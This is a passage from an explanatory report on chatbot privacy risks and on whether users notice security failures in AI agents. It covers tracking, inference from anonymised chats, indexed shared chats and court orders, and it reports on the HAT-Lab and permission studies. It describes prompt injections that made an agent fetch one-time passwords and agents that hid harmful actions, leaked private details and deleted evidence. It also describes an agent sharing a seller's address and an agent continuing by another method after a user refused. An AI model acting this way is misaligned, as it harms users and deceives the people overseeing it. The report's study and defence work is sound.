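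The figure of 15, which counts chatbots that share chat addresses, is easier to misread. Each chat has its own web address, typically ending in a long code, and advertising and analytics tools collect the address of the current page by default. Someone who opens another person's chat address will normally see a login page, unless the user has made the chat public, so the figure does not mean that 15 chatbots send conversations to advertisers. The address does let a company recognise that several pieces of data belong to the same conversation. The count also seems to include Gemini, whose data went to Google Analytics, a service of the same company, and would be 14 without it.

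Page titles can reveal more than web addresses. Claude's website put a word from the prompt, "pregnancy", into the page title, which Intercom, the supplier of the site's customer-support window, received. Intercom also received the user's name and email address as soon as the page loaded, even if the user never opened that window. It could therefore have linked the user's name to that word without receiving the conversation.

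Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai sent nothing to outside companies. However, Jazlan and colleagues defined an outside company by ownership, so Google did not count as one for Gemini, nor Meta for Meta AI, and both run large advertising businesses. The finding therefore offers little reassurance to a Gemini user who does not want an advertising company to learn about a pregnancy.

A single session per chatbot can prove that a data flow happens, but it is weak evidence that one does not. If a website sent conversation text to an analytics company in one visit out of ten, a single session would miss it 90 per cent of the time, while 30 independent sessions would miss it only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰). The researchers also used only Chrome, which did not block trackers as Safari and Firefox do, and they did not test mobile apps. A browser recording also cannot show what a provider does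 with data after receiving it. For instance, ChatGPT's website sent analytics data to OpenAI's own address in a format associated with two outside services, but users cannot see whether OpenAI passed any of it on.

Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private or temporary mode, and the researchers repeated the test in each. Five of the seven still contacted outside companies, but none sent them any part of the conversation or anything that identified the user. This is encouraging, but the test did not include the worst cases, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, because they had no private mode. Also, the notices users see when they open a private chat mostly concern storage, training and personalisation. The companies had not promised less tracking, so they could increase it again. The provider still receives everything the user types.

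### What someone could infer from anonymised chats

Companies and researchers often remove names and contact details from chats before they use or share them. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* tested how well this protects people. The researchers collected 1,242,109 messages from the complete ChatGPT histories of volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of these messages, 34.5 per cent contained personal information, most often about work, education or habits. Only about 2 per cent of the messages with personal information stated the user's age or gender, so deleting such statements leaves most of the personal information in place.

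The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3, to remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to guess the country, gender and age group of 1,057 users from their remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of guesses for a group that are right) with recall (the share of the group's members that the model correctly identifies). For women, precision was 0.76 and recall was 0.50, so F1 was 2 × 0.76 × 0.50 / (0.76 + 0.50), or about 0.60. The table gives averages across all groups.

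| Guess | F1 if one always guesses the largest group | F1 for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The country result probably overstates how well writing style alone reveals where someone is from. The paper's introduction describes removing the names of places and organisations, but the methods section describes using the software for this only to help count disclosures. A question about buses in Lagos may therefore have kept the city's name. Brazilians were also easy to identify because they wrote in Portuguese.

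The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify people who asked technical questions as male and people who wrote fluent English as American. It correctly identified only half of the women, and placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. A wrong guess can also do harm, for instance if an advertiser uses it to decide who sees a job offer.

The researchers also tested guesses about more sensitive traits in a smaller group of 212 Indian users. The model scored 0.71 for religion and 0.52 for voting preference when guessing from ChatGPT histories. It scored higher on religion when it used the same people's Google and YouTube searches, so chats are not always the most revealing record a person leaves.

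The study shows what a freely available model can infer from chats that look anonymous, and stronger models would probably infer more. It does not show that any chatbot company makes such guesses. Knowing someone's country, gender and age group narrows the search for them but does not identify them. An evaluator should therefore treat "anonymised" chats as a reduced risk, and ask who will hold them and whether they could be combined with the holder's other records.

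### Shared chats in search results

Policies and tests concern what could happen. Incidents show what has happened, although they rarely show how often.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations began to appear in Google searches. Users had created a public link to these chats and then ticked a box. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the box's label, "Make this chat discoverable", and the smaller line underneath, "Allows it to be shown in web searches". OpenAI had therefore told users what would happen, and the box was unticked by default.

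Willison still thinks the confusion was reasonable. To understand the box, a user had to know that a web address can be impossible to guess yet open to anyone who has it, and that "web searches" meant public search engines. Hardly anyone who wants to show a chat to a friend also wants it on Google, so people may not have imagined that the box offered this. OpenAI withdrew the option within days of the press coverage, but by then a researcher had already copied almost 100,000 chats, some of which appeared to contain confidential contracts, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Chats from xAI's chatbot, Grok, also appeared in search results that August, and Fortune (2025) noted that Grok's share button carried no warning.

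A similar exposure affected Claude in July 2026. Reddit users found that a Google search restricted to the web addresses Claude uses for shared chats returned other people's conversations. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Think before you link* (2026), put the number at more than 200 and noted that nobody knew how many users were affected. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, wrote that some chats reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The results did not include chats that users had never shared.

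Before the incident, Anthropic's help page *Share and unshare chats* said that "anyone with the link" could view a shared chat. The menu for switching off a link labelled the chat "Public", but the page did not mention search engines. Someone who sent a link to one colleague could easily have concluded that only that colleague would find it.

In *Ever shared a Claude chat?*, Horne (2026) reported that Anthropic said nobody could discover a link unless a user had shared it, while Google said website owners decide which pages search engines may list. Southern (2026), in *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex*, checked the shared chat pages and found a technical cause. Each page carried a "noindex" instruction, which asks search engines not to list it, but the site also told Google's software not to open these pages, so Google never saw the instruction. A search engine can still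 list a page it has not opened if it finds a link to it elsewhere, for example on a forum.

Anthropic's current help page, *Public links for shared chats*, is much more direct. It explains the noindex instruction, warns that other people may repost a link or keep copies, and advises users to "treat a public link as public".

These incidents show that shared chats can reach strangers, but estimating the probability for any one user would require knowing how many shared links existed in total. If the 200 chats came from 20,000 links, the rate would be 1 in 100, and if they came from 2 million, it would be 1 in 10,000.

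### Courts, police and employers

On 13 May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order came from a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers, who wanted to search the chatbot's answers for copies of their articles. Willison explained at the time that the order covered temporary chats and the output that software developers received through OpenAI's paid service, which the company had previously kept for only 30 days.

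Users had learned from the product that the company would have no copy 30 days after deletion. A court order made that statement, one of the ten checkable statements above, false for many ChatGPT users, although OpenAI had not chosen to change anything. According to Dataconomy, the judge who rejected OpenAI's objections pointed out that its terms of service allowed it to keep data for legal reasons, so a careful reader could have found the exception.

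OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), it continued to hold the chats it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the retained chats excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Two people who deleted similar chats on the same day could therefore face different risks because of where they lived.

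OpenAI later handed over some of the chats it had kept. According to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), the publishers asked for 120 million chats, and the company negotiated the number down to 20 million, which it delivered in December 2025. It had redacted so much that the sample was reportedly unusable. Heavy redaction is good for users' privacy, though the inference study suggests that it may not hide everything.

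Demands for millions of logs will probably account for only a minority of the people whose chats reach a court. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets and Police, Employers or Courts Could Get* (2026) reports on a *Washington Post* investigation that found chat logs in the public records of a dozen recent legal cases. In many, investigators took the chats from the user's own device. A provider's deletion rules do little to prevent this if the user has not deleted the chat. The article also notes that employers may be able to read chats on accounts they manage. A dozen cases over two years is few given how many people use chatbots, but reporters can find only cases in which the chats became public.

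### A risk table for one health question

Suppose the woman who found a lump in her breast types her question into Claude's website, on a personal account with the default settings. The table below combines these sources to assess her case. Likelihood is the chance that each flow happens to her message within a year. Severity is how bad that would be for her. It is "medium" if the recipient could connect her with a health topic, and "high" if people who might use the details against her could read them.

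| Data flow | Recipient | Likelihood | Severity | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of the full message | Anthropic | Almost certain | Medium | Strong: the company states it |
| Use of the message in training | Anthropic | Likely | Medium | Partial: the policy allows it, but outsiders cannot trace one message |
| Her name, email address and a word from the page title | Intercom | Likely | Medium | Strong for the one session tested in 2026, weaker for today |
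| Readable conversation text sent by the browser | Advertising or analytics companies | Unlikely | High | Partial: absent from one session |
| Reading by staff or contractors | People working for Anthropic | Unknown | Medium | Weak: nothing above gives a rate |
| Appearance of a shared chat in search results | Anyone | Zero without a public link, unknown with one | High | Strong that it has happened, weak on how often |
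| Legal demand or search of her phone | Courts, police, opponents in a lawsuit | Very low, unless she is in a legal dispute | High | Strong that it happens, weak on how often |

The severity ratings are judgements that depend on the message and the user. A message about a recipe would rate "low" in nearly every row. A woman applying for life insurance has more to lose than one who has already shared the information with her family and employer.

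Turning the words into numbers and multiplying likelihood by severity to get a single score would be a mistake here, because two of the likelihoods are unknown and the score would have to rely on guesses for them. Marking them "unknown" is also more useful to an evaluator, because it shows what to ask the company. The first question for Anthropic would be how many chats its staff and contractors read, and how it selects them.

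The table can also be used to compare precautions. If the woman opts out of training, Anthropic's stated storage period falls from five years to 30 days. If she uses the private mode, the flow to Intercom should also stop, judging by the one session that Jazlan and colleagues recorded. If she never creates a public link, her chat cannot appear in search results through one. But opting out of training would not help her if someone obtained her unlocked phone while the chat was still in her account.

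## Testing whether users notice security failures in AI agents

The woman with the lump controls what she tells a chatbot, but if she uses an agent, she also has to judge what it does on her behalf. Suppose she asks one to book an appointment at a breast clinic. The agent may search the web, look through her email for an insurance number, fill in a form and pay a deposit. She sees the confirmation and perhaps a few requests for permission, but usually not the web pages and emails that led the agent to take each step.

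Those pages and emails matter because they can contain prompt injections, hidden text that an AI system obeys as if the user had written it. This can happen even when the user has done nothing careless. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a demonstration in which the security team at Brave, a browser company, planted instructions in a web page. When a user asked Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, to summarise such a page, it could fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

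An agent's account of its work may not reveal a security failure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which an attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it in its final answer. In one example, the agent left an urgent email out of a summary that otherwise looked normal.

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that Meta's agent, Muse, negotiated a Facebook Marketplace sale, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising anyone was coming. It was unclear at the time whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used a permission the seller had already given. Jumali (2026), in *Muse AI Meta Bagikan Alamat Rumah Pengguna, Ini yang Terjadi*, later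 traced the incident to a misreading of the permission settings.

Such products are new but spreading. Muse and OpenAI's agent, Dots, had both reached the UK by early December 2026, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026). Edelman found in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March 2026 to 19 per cent in August. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they indicate how many people might soon take up an agent but don't measure how many already have one.

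### The HAT-Lab experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether users notice a compromised agent, reported in *Are You Sure?*. They built a platform called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory) with working copies of things like an email inbox and a folder of CVs. They recruited participants through Prolific and kept 303 after excluding people who had rushed, ignored instructions or given nonsensical answers.

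Participants first answered questions about their trust in AI. Each then did three of nine tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised, while the platform logged what the participant typed and clicked. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the study was about attacks. The last column of the table is a judgement about where the evidence of each failure was.

| Task | What the compromised agent did | Where a user could have seen it |
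|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Used an odd foreign spelling | In the letter |
| Choose a job candidate | Ranked one person too highly | In the CVs |
| Report on a depression questionnaire | Gave a dangerously high score | By adding up the answers |
| Assess an applicant's code | Misjudged its quality | In the code |
| Answer a question with sources | Made up the sources | By opening them |
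| Suggest a software package | Recommended a malicious one | By researching the package |
| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Put health details in the flight booking | In the booking form |
| Answer email | Sent out private details, then deleted the evidence | Almost nowhere afterwards |
| Compare taxi fares | Added $10 to one company's price | On that company's own site |

In a questionnaire about each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a risk. To be counted as correctly identifying the risk, participants also had to describe what had gone wrong.

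### What the headline figures count

Li and colleagues report that 97.0 per cent of participants trusted AI agents and 75.3 per cent felt able to perceive AI risks, but only 8.6 per cent perceived an attack and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly.

The 97.0 per cent includes people who trusted AI only "moderately". The 75.3 per cent for confidence seems to exclude the moderately confident, because adding them brings it to 96.4 per cent. The confidence question was also about spotting errors or unexpected behaviour in general. Someone could be right to feel confident about that and still miss an attack designed to stay hidden.

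The abstract presents 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but this figure and the 2.7 per cent for identifying the attack appear to count tasks instead of people. According to the paper's tables, both come only from the group that saw the weakest warning. The 183 people in that group did three tasks each, and of those 549 tasks, 47 would give 8.6 per cent and 15 would give 2.7 per cent. As shares of all 303 participants, the figures would mean about 26 and 8 people.

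Across all three warning groups, people noticed something wrong in 14.1 per cent of tasks, and 85 of the 303 participants (28 per cent) did so at least once. That is still a poor result, but it is well above 8.6 per cent. A company needs the share of people to estimate how many of its users would ever become suspicious, and the share of tasks to estimate how many attacks would get past them.

### Experts, sceptics and warnings

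Technical expertise gave participants no visible protection. In the group with the weakest warning, people with advanced IT or coding experience perceived something wrong in 6.8 per cent of tasks (about 14 of 207), against 9.6 per cent (about 33 of 342) for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the output while taking the agent's process for granted. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size, and the experts and non-experts did not do the same mix of work, because the researchers steered people with relevant backgrounds towards the coding and medical tasks.

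The evidence on whether sceptical users notice more attacks is mixed. Users who perceived at least one attack had started with slightly less trust in AI (an average of 3.68 out of 5) than those who perceived none (3.96). But when Li and colleagues compared people with high and low initial trust, both groups noticed about 8 per cent of attacks. Confidence also made no difference to how many attacks people noticed.

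Trust in the agent's output during a task was much more strongly associated with noticing attacks. People with low trust noticed 23.2 per cent of attacks, while people with high trust noticed 7.0 per cent. However, they rated their trust after finishing the task, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust making them more likely to notice.

Perception differed more clearly between the three warnings. It was 8.6 per cent with a notice shown once at the start, 20.0 per cent with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0 per cent with an alert that interrupted the user. The alert helped most where checking was easy. It raised perception from 9.8 to 50 per cent in the web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task.

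Among people who missed the attacks, trust often rose when they saw the two stronger warnings. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". This participant seems to have taken the warning as a sign of good security.

In the comparison of warnings, the paper's methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results section uses groups of 183, 60 and 60. If people were not randomly assigned to these groups, some of the difference between warnings could come from differences between the groups.

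### What the experiment leaves out

Seventy per cent of the participants were under 35, 89 per cent had a degree and 39 per cent worked in IT. Older people with less experience of AI might notice fewer security failures, or might be more wary.

Participants also had nothing of their own at risk, since the inbox and the taxi money belonged to the experiment. They were paid for their time, so finishing the task was a sensible priority. People may check a payment from their own account more carefully. But a 40-minute study can't reproduce the carelessness that may follow months of good results. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users often decided whether to check further based on whether the result visibly worked, and a hijacked agent can produce a result that works.

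Some of the questions may have revealed what the study was testing. In the published example, the questionnaire for the cover-letter task ends with a statement that someone had manipulated a letter and a question about how serious that was. Participants who had read this had reason to be suspicious when answering about the next task, which would raise the perception rate.

The most serious gap is that Li and colleagues report no tasks in which the agent worked properly, so readers can't tell how often the same people would have called a normal result questionable.

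### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

A participant who answered "yes, something was unusual" after every HAT-Lab task would have scored 100 per cent, even if they could not recognise an attack. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) similarly argues that people who check automated work can catch every error by rejecting everything if false alarms are not penalised.

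Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell good from bad from the mere readiness to say "bad". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies its standard measure, d′, to people checking AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real problems that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases they flag. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 2 per cent becomes about −2.05. A d′ of 0 means people do no better than guessing.

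The hit rates below are from HAT-Lab. The false-alarm rates are invented, since the real ones are unknown.

| Warning | Attacks noticed | False alarms (assumed) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 8.6% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Interrupting alert, if false alarms stay the same | 25.0% | 2% | 1.38 |
| Interrupting alert, if false alarms rise too | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.69 |
| Interrupting alert, if people flag at random | 25.0% | 25% | 0 |

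The published result is compatible with every row for the alert, so the alert may have doubled people's ability to recognise an attack or only made them more willing to say that something looked odd.

False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where most tasks are harmless. Suppose attackers compromise 1 in 1,000 tasks, and users notice 25 per cent of the attacks and wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the normal tasks. In 100,000 tasks, they will flag 25 attacks and 1,998 normal tasks. Only about one suspicion in 80 will be right, and people whose suspicions are usually wrong may reasonably stop acting on them.

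The alert in HAT-Lab could be right every time because the researchers had planted the attacks themselves, but a real product would need software to decide when to interrupt the user. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two detectors on 8,400 emails, some of which falsely claimed to have the user's authority. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

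A better test would give each person normal and compromised tasks in random order and ask the same question after each. Some of the normal tasks should contain harmless content that looks suspicious. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), which tests software, not people, uses harmless notices in the same format as its attacks. An email reminding staff to bring a laptop to a meeting also contains an instruction, but it is meant for a human reader. If participants flag that email as often as a real attack, they are reacting to the format.

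### What a permission request lets users judge

Many agents ask before they act, which seems easier for users than spotting a problem afterwards. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The commercial agents tended towards extremes, either asking often or leaving decisions to a language model that users could barely see or control.

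Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, but Claude still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the browser it controlled, and it opened Gmail freely. They conclude that asking for permission can make users appear to have more control than they do. They tested the products in May and June 2026 and could only observe them from outside, so an evaluator should repeat the check on the current version.

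When a request does appear, what a user can judge depends on its wording. "Pay a £50 deposit to the clinic" lets the woman check the amount and whether she wanted to pay at all, but not whether the account number came from the clinic or from a fake page. Requests from coding agents can be even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 31 of them partly to requests that displayed a command without explaining its effect.

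Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of error. In the experiment, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. Every request described the action in plain language.

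People who had to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones, while 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones went ahead. This gives a d′ of roughly 1.8, so they could tell the two apart fairly well. The figure isn't comparable with HAT-Lab's results, because Yan's requests described every action accurately and an attacker has no reason to do that. It also depends on which actions count as overstepping. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would consider helpful.

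A second group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. They blocked only 40 per cent of unrequested actions, but felt about as much in control as everyone else. Yan worked alone, without review by an ethics board, and no participant risked real money or data, but the result for this group still held when Yan excluded participants recruited later.

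### Why repeated requests lose effect

Repeated approval requests make careful judgement less likely. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of requests, and only three read them carefully. Of the 290 reports about file problems, 80 involved actions the user had let the agent approve automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

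*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking users for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent asks about its 10 riskiest actions a day, which include 60 per cent of the harmful ones, and the user catches 80 per cent of those. The user then stops 48 per cent of all harmful actions. If the agent instead asks about all 200 of its daily actions, and the user gets tired and catches only 10 per cent of the harmful ones, the share stopped falls from 48 to 10 per cent.

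Choosing the right 10 is hard, though. Several reviewers in the same study judged the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

### Protections that should not depend on the user

Users are a reasonable last check on matters of preference, such as which flight to book or whether to post a photo. They are a poor defence when they cannot see the cause of a failure, when the harm is hard to undo, or when an attack is one case among hundreds of normal ones. Vardanyan argues that program code should enforce the limits in such cases, so that they hold even when text on a web page has misled the model. Vardanyan has a stake in this argument, having founded a company that makes a browser agent, but the evidence on users supports it.

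| Risk | Why users may miss it | Limit that works anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page or email | They never see the text | No access to accounts that the task doesn't need |
| Payment to the wrong party | The amount looks right | A spending cap and a list of approved payees |
| Private data sent to a stranger | It has gone before they look | Sending only to approved recipients |
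| Permanent deletion | They notice when they next need the file | A period in which they can restore it |

In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every unrequested use of that data without blocking any necessary action, but 23 of the 35 people who set rules chose "ask". Denying access by default would have protected them without requiring them to foresee the problem.

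Such limits can block actions the user wants and miss ones they should stop. A list of approved payees would stop the woman's agent from paying a clinic she has never used, so she would need a way to make an exception. The software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. When Yan tested a language model on this task, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the others.

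When a user refuses an agent's request, the refusal should also apply to the outcome, not just to the method the agent proposed. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with another method and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit they had set.

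## Comparing perception with actual risk

Evaluators can compare users' perceptions with the actual risk only if both describe the same thing in the same units. HAT-Lab's figures for confidence and detection do not meet this condition, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of tasks. Three methods avoid this problem.

| Method | What users do | What the evaluator needs | What the result shows |
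|---|---|---|---|
| Marking beliefs | Answer "true", "false" or "don't know" to statements of fact | An audit that settles each statement | How many users are wrong, and in which direction |
| Comparing rankings | Rate two systems or settings on one property | Evidence about that property for both | How many users put them in the right order |
| Checking estimates | Estimate a number or a probability | A measurement of it | How far off users are |

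### Marking beliefs against an audit

*Bot Among Us* (Chou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 374 people which messages a chatbot in a group chat can read on an app they used, such as WhatsApp or Discord, and compared their answers with the access bots actually have on that app. Only 41.7 per cent answered correctly. On WhatsApp and Discord, the most common mistake was thinking that a bot sees only the messages it needs for its work. People who considered themselves knowledgeable were no more likely to answer correctly, so asking users how well informed they are cannot replace testing them.

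The direction of a mistake matters as well. A user is falsely reassured if they believe a system is safer than the audit found, and falsely alarmed if they believe it is more dangerous. For each statement:

R = falsely reassured users / all users asked

A = falsely alarmed users / all users asked

Users can make only one of these errors about any one statement. If staff can read chats, for example, nobody can be falsely alarmed about it. DuckDuckGo's questions about real risks could therefore detect hardly any undertrust.

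To combine several statements, an evaluator can give each one a weight *w* for how much harm a wrong belief about it could do. The severity-weighted gap is then:

G = sum of *w* × (R − A) / sum of *w*

A positive G means that false reassurance outweighs false alarm.

Users who answer "don't know" belong in neither group, and there can be many of them. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* and found that roughly 60 per cent did not know whether their assistant was trained on their conversations.

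### An invented case with 200 users

Suppose 200 users of an invented chatbot answer three statements that an auditor has already settled.

| Statement | Audit | "True" | "False" | "Don't know" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the company's staff can read my chats | True | 70 | 60 | 70 | 30% falsely reassured |
| The health privacy law that binds my doctor also binds this company | False | 80 | 50 | 70 | 40% falsely reassured |
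| Thirty days after I delete a chat, the company no longer has a copy | True | 50 | 90 | 60 | 45% falsely alarmed |

The first result depends heavily on how "don't know" answers are counted. The 60 people who wrongly answered "false" are 30 per cent of everyone asked, but 46 per cent of the 130 who gave a definite answer. Counting "don't know" as a mistake too would raise the figure to 65 per cent. The safest headline figure is 30 per cent, reported alongside the 35 per cent who did not know. With 200 users, the 30 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

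The totals do not show whether the same people made both reassuring mistakes. Depending on the overlap, between 40 and 70 per cent of users could have made at least one, so the evaluator needs to count those users from the individual answers.

Now suppose the evaluator gives the statement about staff a weight of 2, the one about the law 3 and the one about deletion 1:

G = (2 × 0.30 + 3 × 0.40 − 1 × 0.45) / 6 = 0.225

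With these weights, the users are too trusting on balance. But someone who thinks that disbelief in deletion does the most harm, perhaps because it keeps patients from asking about symptoms, might swap the last two weights. G would then be −0.06, and the same 200 people would count as slightly too suspicious. G should therefore always be reported with its weights and with separate figures for reassurance and alarm, since the two can cancel out.

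The evaluator can take the weights from existing studies. *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025) had lay people rate the severity of statements about company policies from 1 to 10. Zou had people choose between imaginary subscription plans with different prices and data practices, and calculated that they would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their chats, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to avoid training. By that measure, a mistake about human review should count nearly four times as much as a mistake about training. The prices were hypothetical, so the ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts.

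Anything that the audit left "unknown", such as how likely staff are to read a message, has to stay out of the score.

### Two chatbots at a German university

An audit can show that one system protects data better than another, though it cannot supply a correct score for privacy concern. An evaluator can then check whether users rate the two systems in the same order. The survey by Hannig and colleagues allows this check because 116 people rated both their university's chatbot and ChatGPT on the same questions. The scores below run from 1 to 5.

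| | University's chatbot | ChatGPT | Order that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy concern | 2.38 | 3.61 | University's chatbot is more private |
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | None, because "trust" covers too much |
| Perceived hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | Unclear |

On average, users were less concerned about privacy with the university's chatbot than with OpenAI's, which matches the order of the actual risk. The university kept chats out of model training and had them processed within the European Union, while OpenAI trains on ordinary users' chats by default. The paper's effect size gives a rough estimate of how many people got the order right. The average difference in concern was 1.15 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. If those differences were normally distributed, about 87 per cent of people were less concerned about the university's chatbot. Hannig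 and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can replace this estimate with an actual count, with a separate group for people who rated the two equally.

Users can correctly judge which chatbot is more private without knowing why. At the end of the survey, participants marked five statements about the university's chatbot as true or false, or said they didn't know. One false statement was that the university had trained the models itself. Of the 116 participants, 21.6 per cent got all five right and 14.7 per cent got none, and the average score was about 2.9. Those with low scores saw almost exactly the same privacy gap between the two chatbots as those with high scores. The low scorers may have relied on the university's logo, which in the terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model is a cue that need not be relevant. Some may also have thought that their words stayed on campus,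 when the default model ran in a Microsoft data centre in Sweden. These people cannot be identified from their test scores, because "don't know" counted the same as a wrong answer.

The result for trust is harder to use. The difference in trust did not reappear among people who regularly used only one of the two systems: users of the university's system rated it 3.33, and ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT 3.27. The privacy gap did reappear, at 2.47 against 3.17. Even a solid difference in trust could not be checked against a correct answer, because people can trust a system for its accuracy, its discretion or its owner. Zou's survey has the same limitation. Of 1,081 people who ranked both ChatGPT and Gemini for trust, 60 per cent put ChatGPT higher. King and colleagues found that OpenAI kept chats indefinitely and Google did not, which would favour Gemini, but nothing suggests that Zou's respondents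 were thinking about storage.

Users in the study by Hannig and colleagues reported fewer hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model, from the university's chatbot than from ChatGPT. The researchers then asked each system 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. They interpret this as a sign of miscalibration, in which users notice fewer errors in the system that makes more.

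The difference on the test is within the range of chance, however. The false-answer rates are 50 and 38 per cent, or 44 per cent for both systems together. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples:

z = (0.50 − 0.38) / √(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.12 / 0.099 ≈ 1.2

Two equally reliable systems would differ by at least this much about 23 per cent of the time. The usual threshold is 5 per cent (z = 1.96). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that standard methods usually understate the uncertainty of small tests, so even this calculation may understate it.

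Both systems presumably answered the same 50 questions, so a better analysis would compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends. The paper does not report results by question, but its totals imply that the difference would be significant at the 5 per cent level in an exact test only if the university's chatbot also failed every question that ChatGPT failed. A single exception would raise the p-value to 0.07.

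A second test gave the opposite result. On 10,000 examples from HaluEval, the university's chatbot was right 71.9 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 70.1 per cent. The difference is small, though too large to be chance. HaluEval also tests whether a model recognises false answers, not whether it gives them. Both systems ran GPT-4o, so they may have been about equally reliable.

Users' reports could also be accurate even if neither system is worse than the other. The questionnaire asked whether people had noticed made-up facts. They used ChatGPT more often, and more of them used it to search for information (67 per cent, against 53 per cent for the university's chatbot). Someone who asks more factual questions has more chances to catch a false answer. The evidence of miscalibration is therefore only suggestive. A fair test would use several hundred questions like those students and staff ask.

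Two weaknesses affect all of these comparisons. Everyone rated the university's chatbot first, so the order of the questions may have influenced the answers. The researchers had also planned for 250 people who used both systems but found only 116, enough to detect the large privacy gap but possibly too few to detect smaller ones.

### Estimating what a model could infer

An estimate shows the size of a user's error as well as its direction. Suppose an evaluator finds that 80 of 100 links in a chatbot's answers support the sentence beside them, and two users guess 95 and 65. Their errors are +15 and −15, so the average error is zero even though both users are well off the mark. An evaluator should therefore report two figures:

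Bias = average of (estimate − measured value)

Typical error = average of the same differences, ignoring plus and minus signs

*Beyond PII* applies the idea to what a language model could infer from a text, which people find much harder to judge. The researchers showed 240 US adults four short comments each from SynthPAI, a set of artificial online comments. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, including age, occupation and place of birth. Only one attribute was inferable from each comment, but participants did not know that. They answered in words instead of numbers, and the researchers counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes.

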